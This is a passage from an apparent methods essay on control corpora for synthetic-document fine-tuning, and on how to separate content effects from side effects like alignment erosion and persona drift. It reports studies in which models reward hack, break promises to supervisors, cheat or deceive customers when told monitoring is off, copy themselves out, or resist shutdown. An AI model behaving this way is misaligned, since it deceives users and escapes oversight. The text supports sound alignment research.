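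The random documents weren't entirely neutral, however. The researchers spread the million documents evenly over 24 topics, including adult content and politics, so a random sample contains some of the material that activates the harmful features. The two sets may also differ in quality, because the chosen pairs were the best thousand from a pool of 50,000 documents, while the random sample started with only 1,100. A control made from gardening articles of the same quality might produce less misalignment.

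The content of plain documents may also affect a model's behaviour on other subjects less than the content of conversations does. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on politically liberal or conservative conversations affected results on a later task that measured gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed how models talked about those subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on later tasks. If that holds generally, a broad change in character after document training is less likely to come from what the documents say.

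### A neutral corpus and a model that was already misaligned

*Propensities Please* fine-tuned Redwood Research's reward-seeking version of gpt-oss-120b on documents meant to change one of the model's beliefs. It also included a rare control with real document training, fine-tuning the model on a neutral corpus of the same length and shape that discussed AI infrastructure but not honesty or testing. The study ran the training three times for each corpus and averaged the results over several checkpoints and test prompts.

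On the main test, the reward-seeking model took a misaligned action in 9 per cent of cases before document training, 16 per cent after the neutral corpus and 33 per cent after the target corpus. The rate therefore rose by 7 points with neutral documents and by 24 with target documents, a difference of 17 points. The researchers rightly say that the neutral corpus did not raise misaligned actions significantly, but it may still have had an effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate after neutral training is 8 to 28 per cent, which is consistent with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 19 if the starting rate is held at 9 per cent.

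The procedure included on-policy distillation, which pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour, so the neutral corpus might also have had a larger effect without it. The researchers also trained the ordinary gpt-oss-120b on the target corpus. Its rate of misaligned actions stayed below 1 per cent, so document training did not create the trait in a model that lacked it.

By contrast, the reward-seeking model became less misaligned on the unrelated tests of honesty and blackmail after training on the target corpus, which the researchers interpret as damage. These decreases would make sense if training on documents weakened a recently trained trait, but they would be odd if it generally made models malicious.

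### A push towards misalignment, or the loss of recent training?

Two explanations fit the damage to refusals in ordinary chat models. Unrelated training might push every model towards misalignment, or it might erode whatever a model learned last. Testing ordinary finished models can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models learned to behave well last and would get worse either way. A test could instead use a model organism, which is deliberately trained to have a bad trait. That model should get worse if unrelated training pushes every model towards misalignment, but better if it erodes what was learned last.

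The erosion view has some support even for training on harmful data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adopts a 2025 argument by Giordani that emergent misalignment is better understood as erosion of existing alignment than as new behaviour. The reward-seeking model in *Propensities Please* also fits this view, since further document training tended to wear away its reward-seeking. Training a separate adapter on the ordinary model and adding it to the reward-seeking one eroded the trait about as much, so the loss doesn't seem to depend on new training overwriting the same adapter weights.

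Erosion is still hard to separate from damage in that model, because its reasoning can collapse during document training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) report a case where damage is an unlikely explanation. They started from a Qwen3-32B model that Li and colleagues had trained to accept its own impermanence, which made it less likely to harm people or copy itself out of a company's systems in test scenarios. They then trained it further on ordinary instructions with answers written by Qwen3-32B. The harmful behaviour came back while the model's score on graduate-level science questions recovered.

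At its worst point, the model had lost 88 per cent of its improvement over the original Qwen3-32B. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on synthetic documents before the alignment conversations lost only 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But later training raised misbehaviour in this model and lowered it in the reward-seeking one. Erosion of earlier training can explain both results, whereas a general push towards misalignment would have raised misbehaviour in both models.

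*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some further evidence that recent training matters most. Synthetic documents about AI behaviour changed a base model's alignment more when researchers added them near the end of pretraining than when they spread them throughout. The pattern was less clear after post-training.

Apparent erosion can also be a change that later training causes in every model. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes models trained not to follow certain cues in their prompts. After 125 steps of further training on ordinary instructions, the Gemma versions had lost between 19 and 45 per cent of their improvement. But the original Gemma also followed cues more after the same 125 steps. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, none of the remaining losses was larger than the variation between runs. This doesn't rule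 out erosion, because the original model's increase could itself be erosion of its earlier post-training. But it does mean that an experiment on a fading trait should also put a model without the trait through the same later training.

Some changes have no consistent direction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the probability that a model would choose particular animals while it trained on data with no preference for any of them. Some probabilities rose, others fell, and some rose briefly and then fell back. The more likely an animal was at the start, the more its probability fluctuated, with correlations of 0.83 for training on written reasoning and 0.87 for training on number sequences. If misalignment behaves the same way, a normal model with a misalignment rate near zero will look stable, while a model organism that misbehaves a third of the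 time could change noticeably for no particular reason.

Changes in both directions also occur outside controlled experiments. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) compared 213 publicly available fine-tuned models with their originals on 1,523 safety prompts. Fine-tuning could make answers safer or riskier, depending on the model and the kind of request. Developers had trained these models for many different purposes, so the comparison shows how much the outcomes vary but can't separate erosion from the other explanations.

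### Persona drift inside the network

A change in character might be visible in a model's internal activity before it reaches the answers. One tool for detecting this is the persona vector, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, researchers obtain one by prompting a model to show a trait, prompting it to suppress the trait, and comparing its activity in the two cases. If $\bar h$ is the average activity at a chosen layer, then

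$$v = \bar h_{\text{show}} - \bar h_{\text{suppress}}, \qquad \text{drift} = \left(\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}\right) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The second quantity measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model towards the trait. Chen and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used them to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. Fine-tuning can add a nearly constant vector to the model's activations, like the offset that Minder and colleagues found in models trained on uniform documents. If that vector points along $v$, fine-tuning has the same effect as steering the model towards the trait.

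Harmless training can cause a lot of this drift without making the answers misaligned. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured the drift along seven such directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and another on safe answers to the same questions. The copies trained on dangerous advice had misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4 per cent, compared with 0 to 0.46 per cent for those trained on safe advice. Yet the drift after safe advice was 72 per cent as large as after dangerous advice in Llama, and 65 per cent in Qwen.

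The direction of the drift doesn't always distinguish harmless from harmful training either. In Llama and Gemma, school mathematics moved the activity in almost the same direction as harmful medical advice, though less far, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. When Nghiem and colleagues used drift along a single "evil" vector to detect misaligned models, they wrongly flagged 25.5 per cent of the safe checkpoints, compared with 2 per cent when they used all seven directions. A researcher who found that a document-trained model had moved towards "evil" would therefore need to know how far a control corpus moves it before blaming the documents' message.

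Vetter and colleagues found a similar effect with web documents. Training on the raw documents that most activated a harmful feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, although human-written text produced little coherent misalignment. A persona feature can evidently become more active without dominating the model's answers.

### Persona drift in the answers

Questionnaires show changes in persona more directly. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested models before and after fine-tuning on code, having them play various characters and answer with ratings from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 73 per cent after training on insecure code and 48 per cent after training on secure code. The increase with harmless code was therefore more than half as large as the increase with insecure code.

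Across four model families, the distributions of answers before and after fine-tuning diverged by an average of 0.57 bits for secure code and 2.03 bits for insecure code. The original models differed from one another by only 0.19 bits on average. Harmless code thus made the models' portrayals of characters cruder, but not necessarily malicious.

The amount of training may also matter. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how often it endorsed statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Most changes were too small to distinguish from noise until somewhere between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens of training. Scores on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed largely stable, so the model hadn't become worse in every respect.

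How much training on correct answers to mathematics problems changed these three traits also depended on the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the largest increase, while fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions produced almost none.

Document corpora usually contain far more than 800,000 tokens, but unlike GSM8K, plain documents don't train the assistant's own answers, so the amount of text alone may not predict their effect. The nearest evidence from document training is the loss of decisiveness measured by Nutter and colleagues, who found that models' preferences became much less consistent after training on documents about several different quirks. Arcadia Alignment suspects that instruction tuning gives a model an assistant persona with mostly coherent preferences, and that further training can weaken this persona. Giving the same personality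 questionnaire to a model after 400,000, 800,000 and two million tokens of gardening articles would show whether plain text has this effect, and whether the persona drifts in a particular direction or just becomes less stable.

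## Which control corpus separates which side effect from the content?

Comparing against a control corpus removes only the side effects that the control also causes. Suppose one copy of a model is fine-tuned on documents about a scheming AI and another on gardening articles. If both corpora shorten the model's reasoning equally, that effect cancels. But if the scheming documents also make the model talk about AI more often, the gardening articles won't reproduce that, and the difference will look like an effect of what the documents say about scheming.

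The table lists eight controls. The first five, ending with documents asserting the opposite trait, are ordered from least to most similar to the target run. The other three change the word order, the format or the model, and are for different questions.

| Control | What it shares with the target run | What still differs | What it can subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Test prompts and judge | Everything about the training | Nothing, but it gives the starting point |
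| Ordinary web text | Also training settings, amount of text, absence of chat turns | Machine-written style, uniformity, subject, message | Damage that any plain text causes |
| Machine-written documents on an unrelated subject | Also the generating model and the kinds of document | Subject and message | Also effects of synthetic prose |
| Trait-neutral documents on the same subject | Also the subject and its vocabulary | Message | Also effects of bringing the subject up |
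| Documents asserting the opposite trait | Also the fact that the documents take a side | Direction of the message | Whatever both corpora cause equally |
| Scrambled documents | Words and document lengths | Grammar, meaning, predictability | Effects of vocabulary alone |
| The same content as chats | Facts and message | Format | Effects of the message, which leaves those of the format |
| The same corpus, in a model without the trait | The whole corpus and the training recipe | The starting model | Effects that don't depend on having the trait |

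### Unrelated text

Comparing a trained model with the untouched model shows how far a score has moved, but not why. Researchers still need this comparison alongside every other control, because two trained models may both have moved far from where they started.

Unrelated text is the easiest control corpus to add, but the choice of text can decide the result. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a researcher fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on synthetic documents asserting one of three false claims: bad baking tips such as using frozen butter in cake batter, a new dwarf planet, or mathematics whose answers depend on where you are. A linear probe then used the model's internal activity to estimate how strongly the model represented various statements as true. The score is the probe's average estimate for plainly true statements minus its average for plainly false ones. The researcher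 repeated the training on three existing datasets as controls.

| Training data | True minus false |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| False baking tips | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.73 |
| False mathematics | 0.67 |
| Dialogues for booking trips | 0.88 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | 0.89 |
| Genuine mathematics problems | 0.75 |

The post concludes that false facts specifically make true and false statements harder to tell apart, though it allows that a change of domain can do so too. After training on the baking documents, the score fell by 0.10. If the booking dialogues are the control, the side effect is zero and the content caused the whole fall. If the mathematics problems are the control, the side effect is a fall of 0.13, and the false baking tips appear to have improved the score by 0.03. Neither answer is trustworthy, because none of the three controls resembles a set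 of articles about baking. Training on correct baking advice, written by the same model in the same kinds of document, would have tested whether the falsehoods caused the fall.

Machine-written documents on an unrelated subject make a closer control. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's urban-density corpus is one example. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used another in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* to study subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. They fine-tuned small base models, the "teachers", on synthetic documents that presented an animal, such as the bear, as the one people love most. A "student" model then wrote continuations of ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Each student was paired with a control student, whose "placebo teacher" had been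 trained on synthetic documents that didn't mention animals.

The placebo model was also fine-tuned on machine-written documents, so comparing against it removes the effects of document fine-tuning and of machine-written prose. The comparison can't show whether any documents about bears, even ones that state no preference, would have made the student more likely to name a bear. Tang and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment by deleting the statements of preference from a growing share of the bear documents. The preference that reached the student shrank steadily and became negligible once all the statements were deleted.

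### The same subject with a different message

That last corpus is a trait-neutral control, since it keeps the rest of the documents and drops only the claim. The neutral corpus in *Propensities Please* dropped more than the claim, because it didn't mention honesty classifiers. The target documents were meant to make credible a notice that such a classifier would not check the conversation. Some of the 17-point difference between the two corpora could therefore come from simply reading about honesty classifiers. Documents that describe the same classifier and notices, but don't say whether the notices are reliable, would isolate the claim.

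Researchers who train on questions and answers can hold the subject fixed more easily, by keeping the questions and replacing the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, did this for 12 of the 13 datasets they used to induce emergent misalignment in eight open models. Each control used the same questions, training settings and random seed, but with well-behaved answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment. They ran each model only once on each dataset, so the design can't show how much the results vary between runs. Researchers could build a similar control for documents by giving the generating model the same list of document types and ideas for both corpora and changing only the description of the fictional world.

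Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training GPT-4o on insecure code, used two controls. One was secure code, which keeps the subject and format but removes the flaws. The other was insecure code written for an educational purpose, which also keeps the flaws and changes only the reason for them. Neither made the models misaligned, as one of the paper's authors recalls in the discussion below *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*. So flawed code isn't enough to cause misalignment on its own, and the context has to suggest that the assistant is acting badly. Secure code alone would not have ruled out the flaws themselves as the cause.

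Owain Evans, another co-author, adds in the same discussion that fine-tuning on benign data can produce 1 to 2 per cent misalignment on the usual questions. A control can also be neutral for one outcome but not another. Fine-tuning on secure code left GPT-4o's alignment intact, yet in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* it made the model's role-played ratings much more extreme.

In an informal experiment of the same kind, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* trained GPT-4.1 nano on 200 harmless questions with harmless answers that all had something to do with excrement. The model occasionally gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as encouraging a user to mix household cleaning products. A control model, trained with the same settings on the same questions with normal answers, gave fewer harmful answers.

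But identical settings did not produce equal amounts of learning. The loss started at about 6 nats per token on the scatological answers and about 3 on the normal ones, and both ended near 1. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical token probability of 5 per cent, and 6 nats to 0.25 per cent.) The author notes that the scatological model had in effect received two to three times as much fine-tuning, and doubts that this was the right control. A commenter then rewrote the answers in the language of mystical non-dualism, so that excrement on a pavement became "the same awareness that appears as the walker". The loss on these answers started even higher, at about 7 nats, but the model trained on them became less misaligned than the scatological one. Surprising text is therefore not enough to produce the effect, though it may still contribute.

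### Opposed corpora

Documents that assert the opposite trait take a side just as the target documents do. Suppose that both corpora cause the same side effect $s$, and that their messages add $c_+$ and $c_-$. Then

$$T_+ = U + s + c_+, \qquad T_- = U + s + c_-, \qquad T_+ - T_- = c_+ - c_-$$

The side effect cancels out of the difference between the two runs, whatever its size, if it is equal in both and simply adds to the effect of the message.

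Hu and colleagues trained models on documents stating either that Anthropic's Claude always reward hacks when it can or that it never does. These are the results for the largest model in an internal series, labelled XL, and for Claude Haiku:

| Measure (per cent of responses) | Model | Untouched | Documents against | Documents for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | XL | 4.7 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
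| Reasoning about maximising reward | XL | 0.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| Reasoning about maximising reward | Haiku | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

For reward hacking in XL, the results for the two corpora differ by 5.6 percentage points. If both corpora have the same side effect $s$, the whole gap comes from their messages, but the data don't show how much each message contributed. If $s$ is zero, the message for reward hacking raised it by 4.4 points and the message against lowered it by 1.2. If $s$ is 1.6 points, each message had an effect of 2.8 points, in opposite directions. If $s$ is 4.4 points, the message for reward hacking had no effect and the message against lowered it by 5.6 points. Training a third copy of the model on neutral documents about reward hacking would have measured $s$, but the study had no such copy.

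The rows on reasoning show an effect shared by both corpora. Models trained on either corpus reasoned more about maximising reward, although the change in Haiku after the documents against reward hacking was tiny. Hu and colleagues trace the increase after those documents to a claim in them that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, so the two corpora were not exact opposites. Words related to reward hacking were about equally common in both, but the corpus in favour had three additional facts and was 62 per cent larger (149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million). The difference in size probably matters little, because most of the change in reward hacking came within the first 59 million tokens.

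Hu and colleagues started from pretrained models, which had no chat training to lose, so their results can't show whether document training makes finished models lose refusals or give run-on answers. Document training also seems to have reduced some capabilities. Models without it wrote correct Python functions more often and reached higher rewards in later reinforcement learning. Comparing only the two document-trained models would not have revealed that loss.

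A more exact design keeps every name and topic in both corpora and swaps only who prefers what. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do what they believe will be rewarded by a grader, the automated process that scores their work. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies therefore saw the same amount of text about graders, users, comprehensions and loops.

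The team adopted this design because a simpler one had failed. At first, each copy was trained on documents about only one authority's preference. In models the team had trained to please a known authority, coding style changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' reasoning showed why: after training on documents that said European law requires comprehensions, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership must want them too. The new design prevents that inference because its documents describe the two authorities as openly disagreeing.

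Let $p_1$ be how often the model uses a feature after reading that the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and $p_2$ how often it does so after reading the reverse. The measure is the difference between their logits, here meaning log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

The logit prevents rates close to 0 or 100 per cent from looking immovable just because they have little room left.

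One experiment used two checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The test measured whether a model would break an explicit promise to a supervisor to finish a coding task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent when they said it rewards honesty, a gap of about 4.2 in logits. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of about 0.7.

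After training on either corpus, the early checkpoint broke promises much less often than it had before any document training. A researcher who compared only the two trained copies would miss this drop, and might think that documents about a grader who rewards completion had encouraged 40 per cent of the broken promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both corpora made honesty more salient, which would be an effect of their shared subject. Here, too, neutral documents about promises and honesty could test the explanation.

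Documents with opposite content can depict behaviour or describe what somebody wants. For *Alignment Pretraining*, language models wrote several documents for each test question, in which an AI in a similar situation takes either the aligned or the misaligned action. Pairing the situations matches the documents well, but a model trained on them may simply imitate the AIs it reads about. Højmark and colleagues checked their fictional worlds by hand to keep the text focused on what the authorities reward, so that a change in behaviour would have to come from the model's own response to its belief about those rewards.

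### Scrambled text and chats

Scrambling the target corpus removes its claims but keeps its vocabulary and length, and it is easy to do. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) uses the same kind of control in a different field. Models that predict molecular properties benefited from earlier training on sequences generated by simple procedures. Shuffling the tokens within each sequence eliminated the benefit for all five procedures, so it can't have come from sequence lengths or token counts.

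We can be less sure that scrambled prose has lost its meaning. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave language models written reasoning with its words in random order. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they retained between 62 and 90 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent when random words of the same frequency replaced the originals. The scrambled text was in the prompt rather than the training data, but the result suggests that words such as "Claude", "exploit" and "reward" may still convey something when shuffled.

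Training experiments give mixed results. Cloud and colleagues, who first described subliminal learning, had a teacher model with a favourite animal write lists of numbers, and found that a student model trained on the lists acquired the same preference. Shuffling the numbers across all the lists sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect survived in the small Pythia models, and between 5 and 36 per cent in OLMo models.

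Scrambled documents are also much harder to predict than normal prose, so training on them starts with a higher loss and makes larger updates to the weights. This might damage chat habits more than training on intelligible text would, and a researcher who subtracted that damage would underestimate the effect of the content. Scrambled text would be a poor choice as the only control, but it is a useful addition when a researcher suspects that particular words are responsible for a change.

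Turning the documents into chats tests whether the plain format matters. *Propensities Please* ran a rough version of this test by training only on chats, and reasoning still collapsed. It is hard to match the amount of content in the two versions, because chats train the assistant's own replies and so may instil a trait much more strongly than documents with the same number of tokens. *AuditBench* (2026) includes a measure of trait strength that could help. A language model holds conversations with the trained model in situations that should bring out the trait, and a classifier scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Researchers could stop both runs when the trait is equally strong and then compare refusals, reasoning and run-on answers.

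### The same corpus in a different model

Some experiments test whether training on documents reveals a trait the model already has. Their control is a model without the trait, trained on the same documents. This control matches the corpus better than any other, but it is easy to overestimate what it can show.

The ordinary gpt-oss-120b hardly ever misbehaved after training on the target documents in *Propensities Please*, so the documents don't create the behaviour from nothing. But training on documents could still have the side effect of amplifying an existing tendency. If training on any documents doubled the odds of a misaligned action, the reward-seeking model's rate would rise from 9 per cent to about 16.5 per cent, close to the 16 per cent that the study measured after training on its neutral corpus. A rate of 0.1 per cent would rise to only 0.2 per cent, a change too small to notice.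 Only training on the neutral corpus can reveal a side effect of this kind.

The control is more informative when both models' scores have room to change. Højmark and colleagues used the same documents and settings to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b and a version of it that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5 and its reward-hacking version, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. If the documents made the grader more believable than the other authorities, this bias should affect both models, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

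The two models may still differ in how well they learn from documents. The o3 experiments allow a check on this because the team wrote documents that set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another, as well as documents that set the grader against another authority. Later checkpoints followed the grader more, but the gaps for pairs without the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents should have widened all the gaps.

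### What has to match

A control corpus is only as good as the match between the two training runs. The following should be the same in both:

- **Tokens and number of documents.** Højmark and colleagues gave each of their 24 corpora 4,600 documents and about 10.2 million tokens, with a spread of only 447 tokens. They found that changing the amount of training text moved the results. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also reports that training on fewer documents weakens the traces left in the network.
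- **Length and type of document.** Long documents are a suspected cause of run-on answers, so a control made of short articles could leave that effect in the supposed content effect. Højmark and colleagues also matched the number of facts and document ideas, the structure of the fictional worlds and how favourably the text presented each authority.
- **Generating models.** A pipeline may use more than one. For *AuditBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 invented the fictional world for each behaviour and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the 40,000 documents. A control needs the same models in both roles, and the same revision and filtering.
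- **Mixing and tags.** Ordinary web text and the DOCTAG prefix both change how strongly the training shows in unrelated conversations.
- **Learning rate, batch size, adapter and epochs.** The number of training steps should match as well. Two corpora of different sizes get different numbers of steps from the same number of epochs.
- **Starting loss.** Researchers can measure it on both corpora before they train anything, and a large difference is a warning that one run will change the model more.

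The runs also need repeating, because the same recipe can produce different models. Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b five times on different samples of the same documents, and the final rate of comprehensions ranged from 82 to 86 per cent. That narrow range is reassuring for effects of 30 points or more, but any two samples shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

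The two copies of the model, one trained on each corpus, should also have similar shares of their answers discarded after training. Højmark and colleagues left out answers that were garbled or contained no valid solution, which is sensible when both copies fail equally often. If one corpus makes the model fail more often than the other does, the remaining answers are no longer comparable, and researchers should report how many answers they discarded from each copy.

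### How a neutral corpus can fail

Documents are easier to match on token count than on meaning. *sdf_can_detangle_em*, a set of adapters released in 2026, comes from a study of whether synthetic documents change how strongly a model becomes misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Different versions were trained on documents meant to instil different beliefs, but measurements made after training showed that the first round of documents differed in other ways too. Who was at fault varied along with the AI's character, and some versions saw more documents about harm that happened while others saw more about harm that somebody averted. Any of these differences could affect how a model later responds to bad advice, so the release describes its results as exploratory.

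Reading a dataset carefully might not reveal its side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets that look like ordinary post-training data but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way, such as making it recommend self-harm or resist being shut down. The search found 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours. When machine-learning researchers examined 64 datasets and tried to predict a behaviour that each one induces, they were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time.

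These datasets were found by a deliberate search, so a randomly chosen set of gardening articles is unlikely to have hidden side effects as bad. They also each consist of about 150 questions and answers, not documents. But Ye and colleagues do cite an accidental case, a set of business tasks used in training Claude Opus 4.7 that turned out to have made the model less honest. A researcher can reduce the risk by using two or three neutral corpora on different subjects. If their scores agree, the result is unlikely to be due to one odd corpus. The researcher can also ask a language model to predict each corpus's side effects before training, which takes little effort.

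A corpus can fail through subliminal learning even when no sentence in it is objectionable. Cloud and colleagues argued that subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student starting from the same initial weights, and they found no transfer between independently initialised models. If they are right, a researcher only has to avoid generating documents with a model that shares its initial weights with the model under study. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* ruled out subliminal learning on these grounds, since it used Claude to write training data for a GPT model.

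Tang and colleagues found that the protection is incomplete, though the effect is much weaker across models. They counted how many students had a stronger preference for the animal than any control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14 per cent did, with a median increase of 2.5 points. The clearest Pythia cases came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Control students had similar damage but didn't develop the preference, so the damage doesn't explain it.

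The main danger to a control corpus comes from the instructions given to the model that generates it. In two of the methods that Ye and colleagues used, a system prompt tells a teacher model to have a certain trait. The teacher then rewrites ordinary data or helps select from it, and models trained on the result can acquire the trait. Similarly, if a researcher gives the generator the full description of a scheming AI and asks it not to mention the scheming, the resulting documents may not be neutral. It is safer to give the generator a separate, neutral description. Generating both corpora with a model from a different family than the one being fine-tuned reduces the risk further.

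Documents that deny a claim carry a different risk, because models trained on them may end up believing the claim. Mayne and colleagues reported this effect in 2026 and named it negation neglect. *Research note on negated reward hacking* set out to test whether documents that call certain reward hacks false would teach a model those hacks anyway. A control corpus that keeps saying "the AI does not scheme" might therefore push the model in the same direction as the target corpus, which would make the measured content effect too small. Denial doesn't always have this effect. Most of Hu and colleagues' models reward hacked less after training on documents saying that Claude never reward hacks. Still, it is better for opposed documents to describe what the AI does instead.

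### Control questions

Controls can also be part of the test, and these need no extra training run. The researcher asks the trained model about things that the documents should not change. In *Propensities Please*, the documents were supposed to make a model trust a notice that monitoring was off, so its behaviour when no such notice appears serves as a control. In a test of honesty in sales, a version of Kimi K2.6 told to pursue a hidden goal misled the customer in 11 per cent of conversations with the notice and 3 per cent without it. After document training, the rates were 90 and 14 per cent. The effect specific to the notice is

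$$(90 - 11) - (14 - 3) = 68 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the 11-point rise without the notice is a side effect that a simple before-and-after comparison would have included.

That side effect can be large. In two coding tasks, training raised cheating from 39 to 100 per cent when a notice said that monitoring was down, but also from 3 to 32 per cent when monitoring was active. The effect specific to the notice was therefore 32 points rather than 61. The researchers excluded a third task after seeing the results, which showed that the gap between the two conditions shrank after training, and they describe this analysis as exploratory. In another experiment, they gave the trained model notices that its documents did not support, and misaligned actions hardly increased. This is good evidence that the model had learned about a particular notice rather than a general willingness to cheat.

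For each false claim, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested 20 unrelated statements as control beliefs, such as "Sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins." Training should not have changed the model's belief in these statements, but it did in the 3-billion-parameter model. These beliefs were more stable in the 8-billion-parameter model.

The study also paired statements that should follow from the false claim with their negations. If the model has absorbed the claim, the probabilities of the two should move in opposite directions. In the larger model this happened for the false mathematics, where the consequences became more probable by 0.16 and their negations less probable by 0.26. For the baking tips and the dwarf planet, both kinds of statement became slightly less probable, so the small changes look more like general drift than a change of belief.

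To keep the training subject out of the test, Domingues and colleagues assigned each of 3,202 test questions to a subject area and dropped every question whose subject appeared in the training data. The same filter would suit document-trained models, which often bring up the subject of their documents unprompted. However, it drops many questions when the training data cover many subjects. For one such dataset, made up of false answers, only about half of the questions remained.

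Control statements also need to have the same starting probabilities as the target statements. In the study of false facts, related statements that began with a low probability tended to become more probable, and those that began with a high one tended to become less probable. An unrelated statement to which the model already assigns a probability near 100% may therefore drift for different reasons from one near 50%. Matching the starting probabilities removes that difference.

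## How is the content's share calculated, and what does a missing control do to a result?

Two subtractions separate the content effect from the content-independent effect. Estimating the uncertainty is harder, because two training runs on the same documents rarely give the same score.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A team wants to know whether documents about a scheming AI make a finished model more likely to comply with harmful requests. It trains five copies of the model on those documents and five on neutral documents about AI products. Within each group, the copies differ only in their random seed, which sets the order of the documents and the starting values of the LoRA adapter. The score is the percentage of harmful requests a copy complies with.

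| Model | Score of each run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 5 | 5 | – |
| Control corpus | 3, 14, 6, 13, 9 | 9 | 4.6 |
| Target corpus | 17, 12, 20, 14, 17 | 16 | 3.1 |

The untouched model is a single fixed model, so it has no seeds. The team can sample its answers as often as it likes, so we can treat its 5 per cent as exact. Compliance rose by 11 points in total (16 − 5). The neutral documents account for 4 of these (9 − 5), which leaves a content effect of 7 points (16 − 9), or 64 per cent of the change.

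Each of these figures needs an interval. For the mean of $n$ runs with standard deviation $s$, the 95 per cent interval is the mean plus or minus $t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is 2.78 for five runs. The content effect compares two groups of runs, so the spread of both counts:

$$(\bar T - \bar C) \pm t\sqrt{\frac{s_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{s_C^2}{n_C}} = 7 \pm 2.37\sqrt{\frac{9.5}{5} + \frac{21.5}{5}} = 7 \pm 5.9$$

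The multiplier is smaller here because ten runs give a better estimate of the spread than five.

| Part of the change | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total, $T - U$ | 11 | 7.2 to 14.8 |
| Content-independent, $C - U$ | 4 | −1.8 to 9.8 |
| Content, $T - C$ | 7 | 1.1 to 12.9 |

The team can be confident that compliance rose and fairly confident that the content contributed, but it knows little about the size of that contribution. The errors in the two parts are also linked. If the control runs scored 3 points too high, the side effect would look 3 points too large and the content effect 3 points too small.

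### When the control shows no significant change

The interval for the content-independent part includes zero, so the team could truthfully write that the neutral documents had no significant effect. But it would be wrong to credit the content with all 11 points, because the best estimate of the side effect is still 4 points, and the data are compatible with 9.8, which would be most of the change.

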